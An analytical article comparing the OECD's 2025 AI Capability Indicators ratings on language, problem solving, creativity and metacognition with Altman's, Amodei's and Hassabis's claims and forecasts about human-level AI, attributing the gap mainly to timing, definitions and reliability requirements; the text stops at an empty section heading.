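# OECD ratings of AI in language, problem solving, creativity and metacognition, compared with AI lab leaders' claims about human-level AI

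## What did the OECD rate, and how did it reach its levels?

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales, each with five levels, that compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, released them on 3 June 2025 as a beta version open to comment. Level 1 covers things that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 would reproduce all aspects of the human ability. The OECD's experts placed the best AI of November 2024 at level 2 or level 3 on all nine scales. In 2024 and 2025, the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said that human-level AI was near. Whether these claims conflict with the ratings depends largely on what the ratings measure and which systems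 were rated.

The indicators come from a team called AI and the Future of Skills, which is mainly concerned with how AI will affect work and education. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of the OECD's June 2025 report, offers the scales to policy makers as a way to check technology leaders' claims about AI progress for themselves. It adds that level 5 on every scale could serve as a mark of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities.

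Researchers already had many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems, but the team says hardly anyone outside the field can interpret the scores. The OECD blog post *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.893 on a test called MMLU-Pro. Most people can't tell from that score whether AI is ready for use throughout the economy. Labour economists instead list the tasks that make up each job and ask which of them AI can do, but these lists run to thousands of entries, and a single task usually calls on several skills. The team chose to measure AI against basic human abilities, partly because those abilities stay much the same while AI changes.

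The scales cover several kinds of AI. A large language model (LLM), such as the GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to produce language. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers; o1 was an early example. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Symbolic AI is an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. On each scale, the OECD looks for the highest level at which any of these performs robustly, so a rating can be based on a system unrelated to ChatGPT.

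### How the experts built and applied the scales

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the indicators. For each ability, specialists first chose the relevant dimensions. Language has six: meaning (conveyed by words, grammar and style), modality (speech or text, understanding or producing), number of languages, use of knowledge, reasoning about that knowledge, and learning. The specialists then wrote descriptions of five levels, in order of difficulty for AI, with each level differing in kind from the next.

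Next they looked for evidence, which differed greatly between scales. Language has thousands of tests. Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro, who wrote the language scale, sampled half of the field's roughly 40 types of task, such as translation and question answering, and examined at least one major benchmark for each. For problem solving, Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen found five to ten AI benchmarks for each level. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, as the OECD acknowledges, so Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi worked from examples of what existing systems had produced.

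The experts used their judgement where tests were missing, especially at the upper levels, which describe abilities that few benchmarks measure. Another 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the results in late 2024, some reading the whole framework and others a single scale. The work had taken five years by then. The OECD credits 32 experts with writing the chapters of the companion technical report.

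The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the chapter that lists the ratings, requires a system to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of what a level describes. Occasional success is not enough, however impressive, but the rule sets no minimum success rate, so the experts decide how much failure is too much. The methodology chapter has a stricter version, under which AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level. At least one of the ratings below would not meet that stricter standard.

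### The ratings on four scales

The table gives the ratings for the four abilities that bear most directly on claims about human-level thinking.

| Scale | Headline rating | System behind it | Rating for LLMs | What the next level requires | What level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3, at the lower threshold | LLMs such as GPT-4o | 3 | Level 4: grasp of context, all modalities, many languages including some with little data, continuous learning | Nuance of style, tone and humour; critical thinking with real-time knowledge; any language learnt on the fly; lifelong learning |
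| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners, satisfiability solvers, model checkers | Nearer 1 in the kinds of problem handled | Level 3: turning problems in everyday language into structured models; social and ethical reasoning | Finding and solving unstructured real-world problems that cross several fields and involve social complexity |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Typically 2 | Level 4: adapting and refining work to suit its context, with the creativity of the general population | Intention, full agency and work on a par with world-class human creators |
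| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs; agents typically also at 2 | 2 | Level 3: critical evaluation of one's own knowledge; combining familiar and unfamiliar ideas | Managing trade-offs between goals, resources and skills over long tasks; accurate self-assessment |

LLMs did best on the language scale, but even there the experts put them on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had the wide knowledge and range of languages that level 3 requires, but their analytical reasoning was weak, they tended to hallucinate (present false statements as fact) and they could not learn after training. The experts accepted them at level 3 because they met most of the other requirements, so the rating depends on the "most aspects" rule. For comparison, the experts put Apple's Siri assistant at a low level 2.

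The OECD's wording of level 3 in language also varies. The full scale includes "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning", while the short version in the overview has "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". A model that fails at well-formed analytical reasoning, as the same chapter reports LLMs do, seems unlikely to meet the second description. The sample tasks also need careful reading, because they are meant to match the levels only roughly. Dialogue is among the typical tasks of level 4, although ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public two years before the cut-off.

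The headline rating for problem solving is based on older types of system. To use a symbolic planner, a person writes down a starting state, a goal and the permitted actions, with the conditions and effects of each. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a set of logical constraints all true at once, and a model checker tests whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. The OECD calls such programs superhuman in narrow domains such as logistics planning. Their major limitation is that a person must first translate the situation into formal terms. Much of the difference between the upper and lower levels of the scale is whether a system can do this translation itself and has the common sense and social understanding to notice that there is a problem.

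LLMs have almost the opposite profile. They can take a problem stated in ordinary language, which is a level 3 ability, but Forbus and Kyllonen found them brittle and "more at level 1" in the kinds of problem they could handle. The team's blog post puts LLMs at level 1 without that qualification. The experts also considered OpenAI's o1 preview, released in late 2024, and thought it was still too brittle. Level 1 is more demanding than it sounds, since it includes structured problems like those on typical standardised tests in mathematics, medicine or engineering.

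The level 2 rating for symbolic systems is also puzzling. The full description of level 1 mentions logical constraints, planning and scheduling, which are the tasks solvers and planners handle. Level 2 involves combining qualitative reasoning, for instance about space and time, with quantitative analysis, and foreseeing the several ways in which a situation may develop. Forbus and Kyllonen do not explain in the chapter why they rate symbolic systems a level higher than these descriptions suggest. Reliability seems to explain much of the ranking, since a planner works dependably within its formal domain, whereas the LLMs of 2024 were not dependable.

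The choice of system matters most for creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi define the lower levels by properties of what a system produces. Products at level 1 are valuable, those at level 2 are also novel, and those at level 3 are surprising as well. The overview's example of level 3 is AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that found efficient and unexpected strategies in chess and other board games. According to the overview, LLMs are typical level 2 systems and depend too heavily on earlier human work to produce anything substantially distinct from it.

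The full chapter describes generative models more favorably than the overview does. In it, Franceschelli and Musolesi say novelty and surprise are apparent in recent foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) and in diffusion models, which generate images, and they add AlphaZero as a further example. A few lines later, they write that most generative systems, including LLMs, "struggle to produce surprising outputs". Both passages may be right if these models surprise people occasionally but not reliably, and the overview does call current outputs "occasionally surprising". Still, a reader of the full chapter could fairly conclude that some generative models had reached level 3, while a reader of the overview would conclude that they had not. Without a benchmark, the evidence does not settle which conclusion is right.

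The fourth scale concerns metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and judge what one does and doesn't know. Part of it is calibration, or how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen used a more quantitative method than their colleagues. They described levels of demand a task can make, without reference to humans or machines, and estimated the demand of each question in three tests from BIG-bench, a large collection of LLM tests published in 2022. In one test, the model has to identify which pieces of information are needed to answer a question. In another, Known Unknowns, it has to judge whether a fact is likely to be knowable at all. The third, VitaminC, involves reasoning about conflicting evidence. Hernández-Orallo and Chen then compared the models' performance with the estimated demands. They also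 used general benchmarks as a contrast to see whether the questions were sensitive to metacognition or merely hard.

On this evidence, Hernández-Orallo and Chen put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". The overview, however, lists level 2 as typical of the most advanced LLMs because they struggle to evaluate their own knowledge. The OECD may have rounded the range down, as a rule about consistent performance would require. But neither model was the newest at the cut-off, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-3.5 earlier. It would be strange if the best models of late 2024 did worse than these two.

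The tests are also narrow compared with the scale they support, because they consist of questions to answer, while most examples in the level descriptions are tasks for an assistant or a robot. At level 2, an assistant does the weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces unavailable products sensibly and asks the customer only when in doubt. At level 3, a robot meets a type of door handle it has never seen. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file with a name like "eclipse", decide how close a match will do, and email it to someone. This rating has the most explicit measurement behind it of the four, but the tests give little evidence of whether a system could do such tasks.

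### Reading a 2 or a 3

The OECD's levels are ordered, but the distance between them isn't fixed. The step from 4 to 5 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3, so a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that AI is a little over halfway to human ability.

Every rating fell at 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it constructed the scales. The experts put developments that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and those that remained at the upper ones, so the state of the art was bound to fall in the lower middle. If the experts had divided past progress into more steps and future progress into fewer, the same systems would have received higher numbers. The useful information is therefore in the descriptions on either side of a rating. The OECD also expects many researchers to disagree with its judgements about the state of the art in 2024 and about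 how it spread capabilities over the five levels.

The human standard that AI is compared with also varies. Level 5 is supposed to mean human equivalence, but on the creativity scale it requires an international bestseller or a fashion style that dominates the market, which most people would not achieve. Level 4 on that scale already "mirrors the creativity of the general population", and its examples are a wedding speech, a letter to a newspaper and a journal entry. The methodology chapter lists this inconsistency among the things to fix, since some scales compare AI with average performance and others with experts. The blog post does not mention the problem when it concludes that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales".

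The nine scales fit together loosely. Systems overcome hallucination at level 5 of the knowledge and memory scale, and critical thinking likewise appears at level 5 of the language scale, but critical evaluation of one's own knowledge already appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD points this out and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. Until then, a 3 on one scale and a 3 on another are separate judgements by separate groups, and averaging them would mean very little.

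### The ratings since June 2025

The OECD planned to make a first update in early 2026 and to start a monthly survey of experts that year. The update was to cover newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which the team's blog post left to "the next edition". The technical report, published in November 2025, describes the methods in detail and includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that the OECD had left out of the beta release.

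The OECD does not seem to have published newer ratings. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which was drawing comments in February 2026, still has "beta version" in its title and lists keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for the year. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition in June 2026. In September, Karamanli (2026) described the indicators as "currently published in beta form" in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

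*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, another OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), uses the nine scales to describe four possible futures for AI. Its starting table reproduces the late-2024 ratings and dates them correctly. In the scenario where progress stalls, however, the paper uses these same ratings as the 2030 scores and gives the change "from 2025" as roughly zero. This in effect assumes that no rating changed during 2025, even though the paper draws on information up to October 2025 and reports gold-medal performance by AI at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Hobbs and colleagues do not present the scores as a new assessment.

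The most ambitious use so far is *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026. It compares the abilities an occupation requires with AI's abilities on the nine scales, and computes an "AI Capability Gap" between them. A small gap means that AI is already close to meeting the job's demands, so the job is more exposed. Current AI comes closest to meeting the demands of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on contextual judgement, understanding of other people and responsibility. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD stressed that the measure does not predict automation or job loss.

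The paper's abstract refers to "current AI systems" without dating the ratings it uses. They most likely come from the November 2024 set, the only one the OECD is known to have published. If so, the gaps describe AI as it was a year and a half before the paper came out, and they would be too wide on any scale where AI has since moved up a level.

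## What did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis say about human-level AI?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis meant different things when they said in 2024 and 2025 that human-level AI was near. Most of their statements were forecasts. A few described models that people could already use, and in one statement Altman claimed to know how to build AGI. Only the descriptions of existing models can conflict directly with the OECD's ratings.

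### Sam Altman

In "The Intelligence Age", an essay published on his website on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that "superintelligence in a few thousand days" was possible, that it might take longer, and that he was confident of getting there. Superintelligence means AI that goes well beyond human ability, so Altman gave no date for AI that matches it. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 days almost fourteen, a wide range that would put the date somewhere between 2030 and 2038. Altman's main reason was that AI kept improving with scale. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his claim that "deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems", and notes that AI still made things up and behaved unpredictably.

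In "Reflections", dated 5 January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not explain the traditional understanding, but Time pointed to OpenAI's long-standing definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman gave no date for AGI, saying only that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and change what companies produce. Fortune (2025) reported that, two weeks later, posts by OpenAI employees had led some enthusiasts to think the company already had AGI. Altman replied that OpenAI had not built it, and told them to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

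On 9 February, in "Three Observations", Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and defined it more loosely as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". A system could meet this definition without outperforming anyone or working on its own. In a footnote, he said he did not intend to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

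Altman's three observations are about economics. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Third, he thinks the value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so he expects investment to keep growing. Together they make a case that progress will continue, but they give no date for human-level AI because the first observation doesn't define a unit of intelligence that could be used to specify the human level.

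As a fairly modest example of what was coming, he asked readers to imagine an agent that could eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things.

Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on 10 June 2025, a week after the OECD released its indicators. In it he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and had recently built systems "smarter than people in many ways". He also wrote that in some sense ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". His next sentence is about the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it, so he seems to have meant its reach more than its ability. He came closest to calling existing models human-level when he asked,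 in parentheses, how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020. He also forecast that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

The day before OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Altman told journalists that it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). In the launch broadcast, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to the transcript on Coconote. These are the strongest claims that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis made about an existing model in 2024 or 2025.

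The evidence OpenAI presented in the broadcast was narrower. In the transcript *LIVE* (2025), Altman's colleagues report high scores on tests of coding, mathematics and health questions, and a result above most human experts on a test of reasoning about images. One of them then has GPT-5 explain a middle-school physics topic and write an interactive demonstration of it. GPT-5 writes nearly 400 lines of code for the demonstration in about two minutes, which is impressive but is not doctoral research.

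Altman also said that GPT-5 was not AGI, so he did not consider expertise on demand enough for AGI. According to Semafor, he gave continual learning as an example of what the model lacked. Continual learning means that a model can keep learning from new experience after training and retain what it learns. He still called GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI".

In spring 2026 OpenAI published a statement of principles under Altman's name. OpenAI still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but gives its goal as putting "truly general AI" in as many people's hands as possible. TechRadar noted that the document seldom mentions AGI and contrasted it with Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity". But Altman used the term only once in that essay too and otherwise wrote about superintelligence, so his emphasis had already shifted by mid-2025. When GPT-6 came out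 in September 2026, Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* reported that OpenAI was calling it close to AGI. That claim puts a model already in use near human level, though Pickr attributes it to the company and not to Altman personally.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, so he wrote about "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He meant a model, probably similar in form to today's LLMs, with six properties. Anthropic (2025) gave a shorter version of this definition in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025.

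| Property | Amodei, October 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
| Interfaces | Uses text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet, with more skill than the most capable people | Can use every interface open to a person doing digital work |
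| Autonomy | Carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs it | Much the same |
| Physical world | Has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Much the same, with manufacturing tools added |
| Numbers and speed | Millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not in the list |
| Cooperation | Copies work separately or together, as people do | Not in the list |

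Amodei summed up these properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Training a model takes a huge number of computer chips, and a company can then use the same chips to run millions of copies of it. If each copy thinks as well as a top scientist, together they would be something like a nation of top scientists. Amodei noted that the models of 2024 already read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about twenty seconds, so his forecast is mainly about how good the work will be and how long a model can carry on without help, rather than about speed.

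Amodei's definition of powerful AI is in most respects a higher standard than AGI. A system that could do everything an average office worker does at a computer would not meet it. But the definition leaves out some human abilities, since it does not require a body and continual learning is not one of its six properties. In a footnote, Amodei counts both ordinary training and temporary learning within a single context as ways for AI to learn. A system may not be able to do weeks of work like a good employee without retaining what it learns along the way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent a segment of his 2026 interview with Amodei on whether continual learning is necessary.

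Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He set timing aside to focus on the five to ten years after such a system arrives. Even then he did not expect instant transformation, because experiments take time, data may be lacking, and laws and people's habits change slowly.

Amodei explained his reasoning about dates a month later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said models had gone from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate, and were now "starting to get to PhD level". Extending that trend by eye, he said, makes you think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". He admitted that people could dispute which tasks the comparison fits, and that it might not happen at all. Nine months later, Altman presented GPT-5 with almost the same comparison to levels of education.

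At Davos in January 2025, Amodei described AI that would be "better than almost all humans at almost everything". Windows Central quotes him as saying that he did not know whether this would come in 2027, and that it could plausibly take longer, though not much longer. Slashdot's headline gave the date as "shortly after 2027". In February, Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit gave the clearest range of the period, saying the "country of geniuses" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

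Anthropic was less careful in its dealings with the White House. In the body of the March submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in the introduction it wrote that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic went further on its website, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written nothing so definite. Anthropic's standard for powerful AI was also somewhat lower than Amodei's. A system only had to match a Nobel Prize winner, and it no longer had to write novels or run as millions of fast copies.

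In January 2026 Amodei published another essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, and wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one to two years away. He said that if progress stayed exponential, which he called uncertain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. His earliest date had slipped from 2026 to about 2027, but he does not seem to have regarded this as a failed forecast, since he told Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two".

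### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. He measures AI against the human brain because he considers it the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. Under this definition, a system that lacks even one of these capabilities is not AGI, however good it is at everything else.

He also expects AGI to be capable of real invention. He has proposed testing whether a system that knew only what Einstein knew could arrive at general relativity, and whether a system could invent a game as good as Go rather than find a brilliant move in an existing game. AlphaZero, which his company built and the OECD used as its example of level 3 creativity, would pass neither test.

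In February 2024 Hassabis told Patel that AGI-like systems within a decade would not surprise him. On the Big Technology podcast in January 2025 he estimated three to five years, and said AI still lacked reliable reasoning, planning at several levels of detail, long-term memory and the ability to come up with new hypotheses. At a press briefing in London that March, he estimated five to ten years. The two 2025 ranges meet at about 2030, which is also when DeepMind's founders would have expected to finish the twenty-year project they planned in 2010.

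In September 2025, five weeks after the GPT-5 launch, Hassabis told the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that it was "nonsense" to describe current models as PhD intelligences, as competitors were doing. He said the models had some PhD-level abilities, but not in every area, and could still fail at high-school mathematics or simple counting if someone worded the question in a certain way. He again said that they lacked continual learning and that one or two breakthroughs might still be needed, and he repeated his estimate of five to ten years.

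Hassabis's disagreement with Altman is narrower than the word "nonsense" suggests. Both said that existing models were not AGI, partly because they lacked continual learning. They disagree about whether "PhD-level" fairly describes a system that gives expert answers in many subjects but gets some easy questions wrong. Hassabis has the stronger case if the phrase describes a person's general competence. Altman's wording is easier to defend as a description of what a conversation with GPT-5 is like, although "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" goes beyond that.

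In a discussion with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. He expected progress to be fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slower in the natural sciences, where someone has to run experiments. His date and definition of AGI were essentially the same as the year before.

### Which statements were about existing models?

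Altman's description of GPT-5 as PhD-level is a claim that a current model was near human level, but only in expertise. His parenthetical mention of "something close to AGI by 2025" is a broader claim of this kind, though he did not define the phrase. Amodei made a weaker claim when he said that models were starting to reach PhD level. The other statements from 2024 and 2025 do not claim that current models were near human level. Altman could have been right that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Amodei right that powerful AI might arrive in 2026, even if the models of the time were far below human level.

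| Speaker | Date | Claim | Type of claim | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in a few thousand days, perhaps longer | Forecast | None; superintelligence is beyond human level |
| Altman | 5 January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Know-how | "Traditional" AGI, probably outperforming people at most economically valuable work |
| Altman | 9 February 2025 | Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view | Forecast | Human-level problem solving in many fields |
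| Altman | 10 June 2025 | Superintelligence is close; "something close to AGI" has arrived | Forecast, with a near-parity claim in passing | None |
| Altman | 6–7 August 2025 | GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert in anything, but is not AGI | Near parity in expertise | None stated; AGI would need continual learning |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | Forecast | Powerful AI, with six properties |
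| Amodei | November 2024 | Models are starting to reach PhD level; the trend points to 2026 or 2027 | Partial near parity, and a forecast | Levels of education |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything, in 2027 or somewhat later | Forecast | As worded |
| Amodei | February 2025 | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Forecast | Country of geniuses |
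| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Forecast | Powerful AI, shorter list |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI more capable than everyone, perhaps in one to two years | Forecast | Country of geniuses |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | Forecast | All human cognitive capabilities |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Forecast | The same |
| Hassabis | September 2025 | Current models are not PhD-level overall; AGI in five to ten years | Denial of near parity, and a forecast | The same |
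| Hassabis | January 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Forecast | The same |

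## Why do the OECD levels and the lab leaders' statements differ?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from dates, because the OECD rated the AI of November 2024 and most of the lab leaders' statements were forecasts. The rest comes mainly from what each side counts as human-level AI, how reliably they expect it to work and which people they compare it with. Commercial motives probably affected how the companies worded their claims, but they explain the dates less well.

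### Timing

The ratings were about seven months old when the OECD published them. Altman called GPT-5 a PhD-level expert two months later, so he was describing a model the OECD had not rated.

The ratings also cannot show that a forecast is too optimistic, because the scales don't indicate how long AI takes to move up a level. AI might stay at level 3 for a decade or pass through level 4 in a year. Anyone who thought 2026 was far too early for Amodei's powerful AI needed other evidence, such as how fast models were improving at particular tasks.

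Timing explains only part of the difference. Amodei said that models were "starting to get to PhD level" in November 2024, the same month the OECD finalised its ratings and put LLMs near level 1 in problem solving. These two judgements may be compatible, because level 1 covers exam-style problems. A model could do well on doctoral exam questions and still be near that level.

### What counts as human-level AI

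The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as the mark of AGI, which is stricter than its own description of AGI as having cognitive and social abilities. Two of the scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are about physical work, and the best systems were at level 2 on both. The OECD also kept GPT-4o at level 2 on social interaction partly because it has no body. Amodei's powerful AI could do the work of Nobel Prize winners at a computer without reaching level 5 on all nine scales.

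In another respect the OECD's test is too easy. Each headline rating is that of the best system on that scale, so nine specialised systems could in principle each earn a 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. To test for AGI convincingly, the OECD would have to rate a single system on every scale.

The OECD presents its scales as an improvement on a Google DeepMind proposal usually called "Levels of AGI". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI by how well it performs and, separately, by the range of tasks it can do. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median adult with the relevant skill, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A competent AGI must reach the median on most cognitive tasks, be able to learn new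 skills and know when to ask for help, but it does not have to do physical work. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as emerging AGI.

The OECD objects that "outperforms 100% of humans" is an abstract standard and hard to measure, but Morris and colleagues apply it only to superhuman AGI, their top level. Competent AGI, which they consider the best match for many earlier ideas of AGI, doesn't require it. A more serious weakness is that they don't specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must pass. The OECD describes its levels more concretely, but it also has few tests for the upper ones.

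DeepMind and the OECD can give the same system very different ratings. DeepMind places AlphaZero at its highest level, as a superhuman system in a narrow field, based on how well it plays. The OECD places it at level 3 on its creativity scale, based on how original its strategies are.

Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI with virtuoso AGI on DeepMind's scale. The looser definition Altman gave in February 2025 seems closer to competent AGI. If so, his standard fell by about two levels in five weeks.

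| Definition | What AI must do | Whom it must match | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, level 5 on nine scales | Reproduce all aspects of nine abilities | Varies from average people to world-class experts | Yes |
| DeepMind 2023, competent AGI | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | The median adult with the skill | No |
| DeepMind 2026 framework | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with at least upper secondary education; no single pass mark | Motor control is a small part of one faculty |
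| OpenAI's long-standing definition | Most economically valuable work | Must outperform people | Unclear |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Most relevant intellectual fields, and long tasks without help | Must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | No, but it can control robots |
| Hassabis's AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | People in general | Not specified |

DeepMind's newer framework is closer to the OECD's approach. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They propose giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, and calculating the percentage of people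 the system outperforms on each faculty. This would produce a profile of a single system, avoiding the OECD's problem of combining the best results of several. A system below the median on any faculty would have a significant weakness, however well it did on the others.

The two profiles still differ in content. The OECD has a whole scale for creativity, while Burnell and colleagues don't treat it as a separate faculty because judgements of quality are subjective and depend on the field. They test related abilities instead, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. They require mastery of at least one language and count knowing more languages as knowledge. The OECD's level 5 for language requires picking up any language on the fly, which most people can't do. A model fluent only in English could therefore match people on DeepMind's language tasks and fall well short of the OECD's level 5.

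The DeepMind framework is so far a plan for measurement, and its published profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, it also launched a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows that whether current AI counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim passed only under those based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's 2023 levels, definitions based on human intelligence tests, and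 definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result for economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another assessor might reach different verdicts, but the definitions do measure different things.

Definitions therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement over whether AGI is near. Amodei has one of the most demanding standards in the table and some of the earliest dates, so he must also have expected faster progress than Hassabis did.

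### How reliably AI must work

The OECD rates AI on what it does reliably, while people who claim that AI is at expert level often point to its best results, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5. The rating and the claim can both be accurate for the same system, particularly when a task has many steps.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If the steps are independent, the agent completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its tasks. To complete 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A demonstration that showed the best of five independent attempts at each task could still show the agent succeeding on about 89% of tasks, while a customer relying on its first attempt would see it fail on about 64%.

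Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may fail every time at a task it doesn't understand, in which case extra attempts don't help much. It may also correct its own mistakes. If the agent in the example caught and corrected half its errors, it would finish about 60% of tasks. Metacognition matters so much for agents partly because checking their work well can make up for some unreliability in individual steps.

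Other researchers also ask for reliability, as the OECD does. Morris and colleagues argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with several steps.

Results from 2025 show the same contrast. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, report that leading models scored 85–88% on a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts averaged about 70%. They also cite a web-search test of AI agents in which the best systems reached 50–70% of human performance. AI can therefore appear better than experts or worse than ordinary people, depending on the test.

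The OECD's requirement that AI perform reliably probably explains most of the disagreement over "PhD-level" models. If its experts had judged LLMs' problem solving by their best results and overlooked their brittleness, the rating might have been as much as two levels higher. The requirement explains less of the difference from Amodei's forecasts, because his "powerful AI" must also carry out tasks lasting days or weeks, which an unreliable system could not do.

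### Which people AI is compared with

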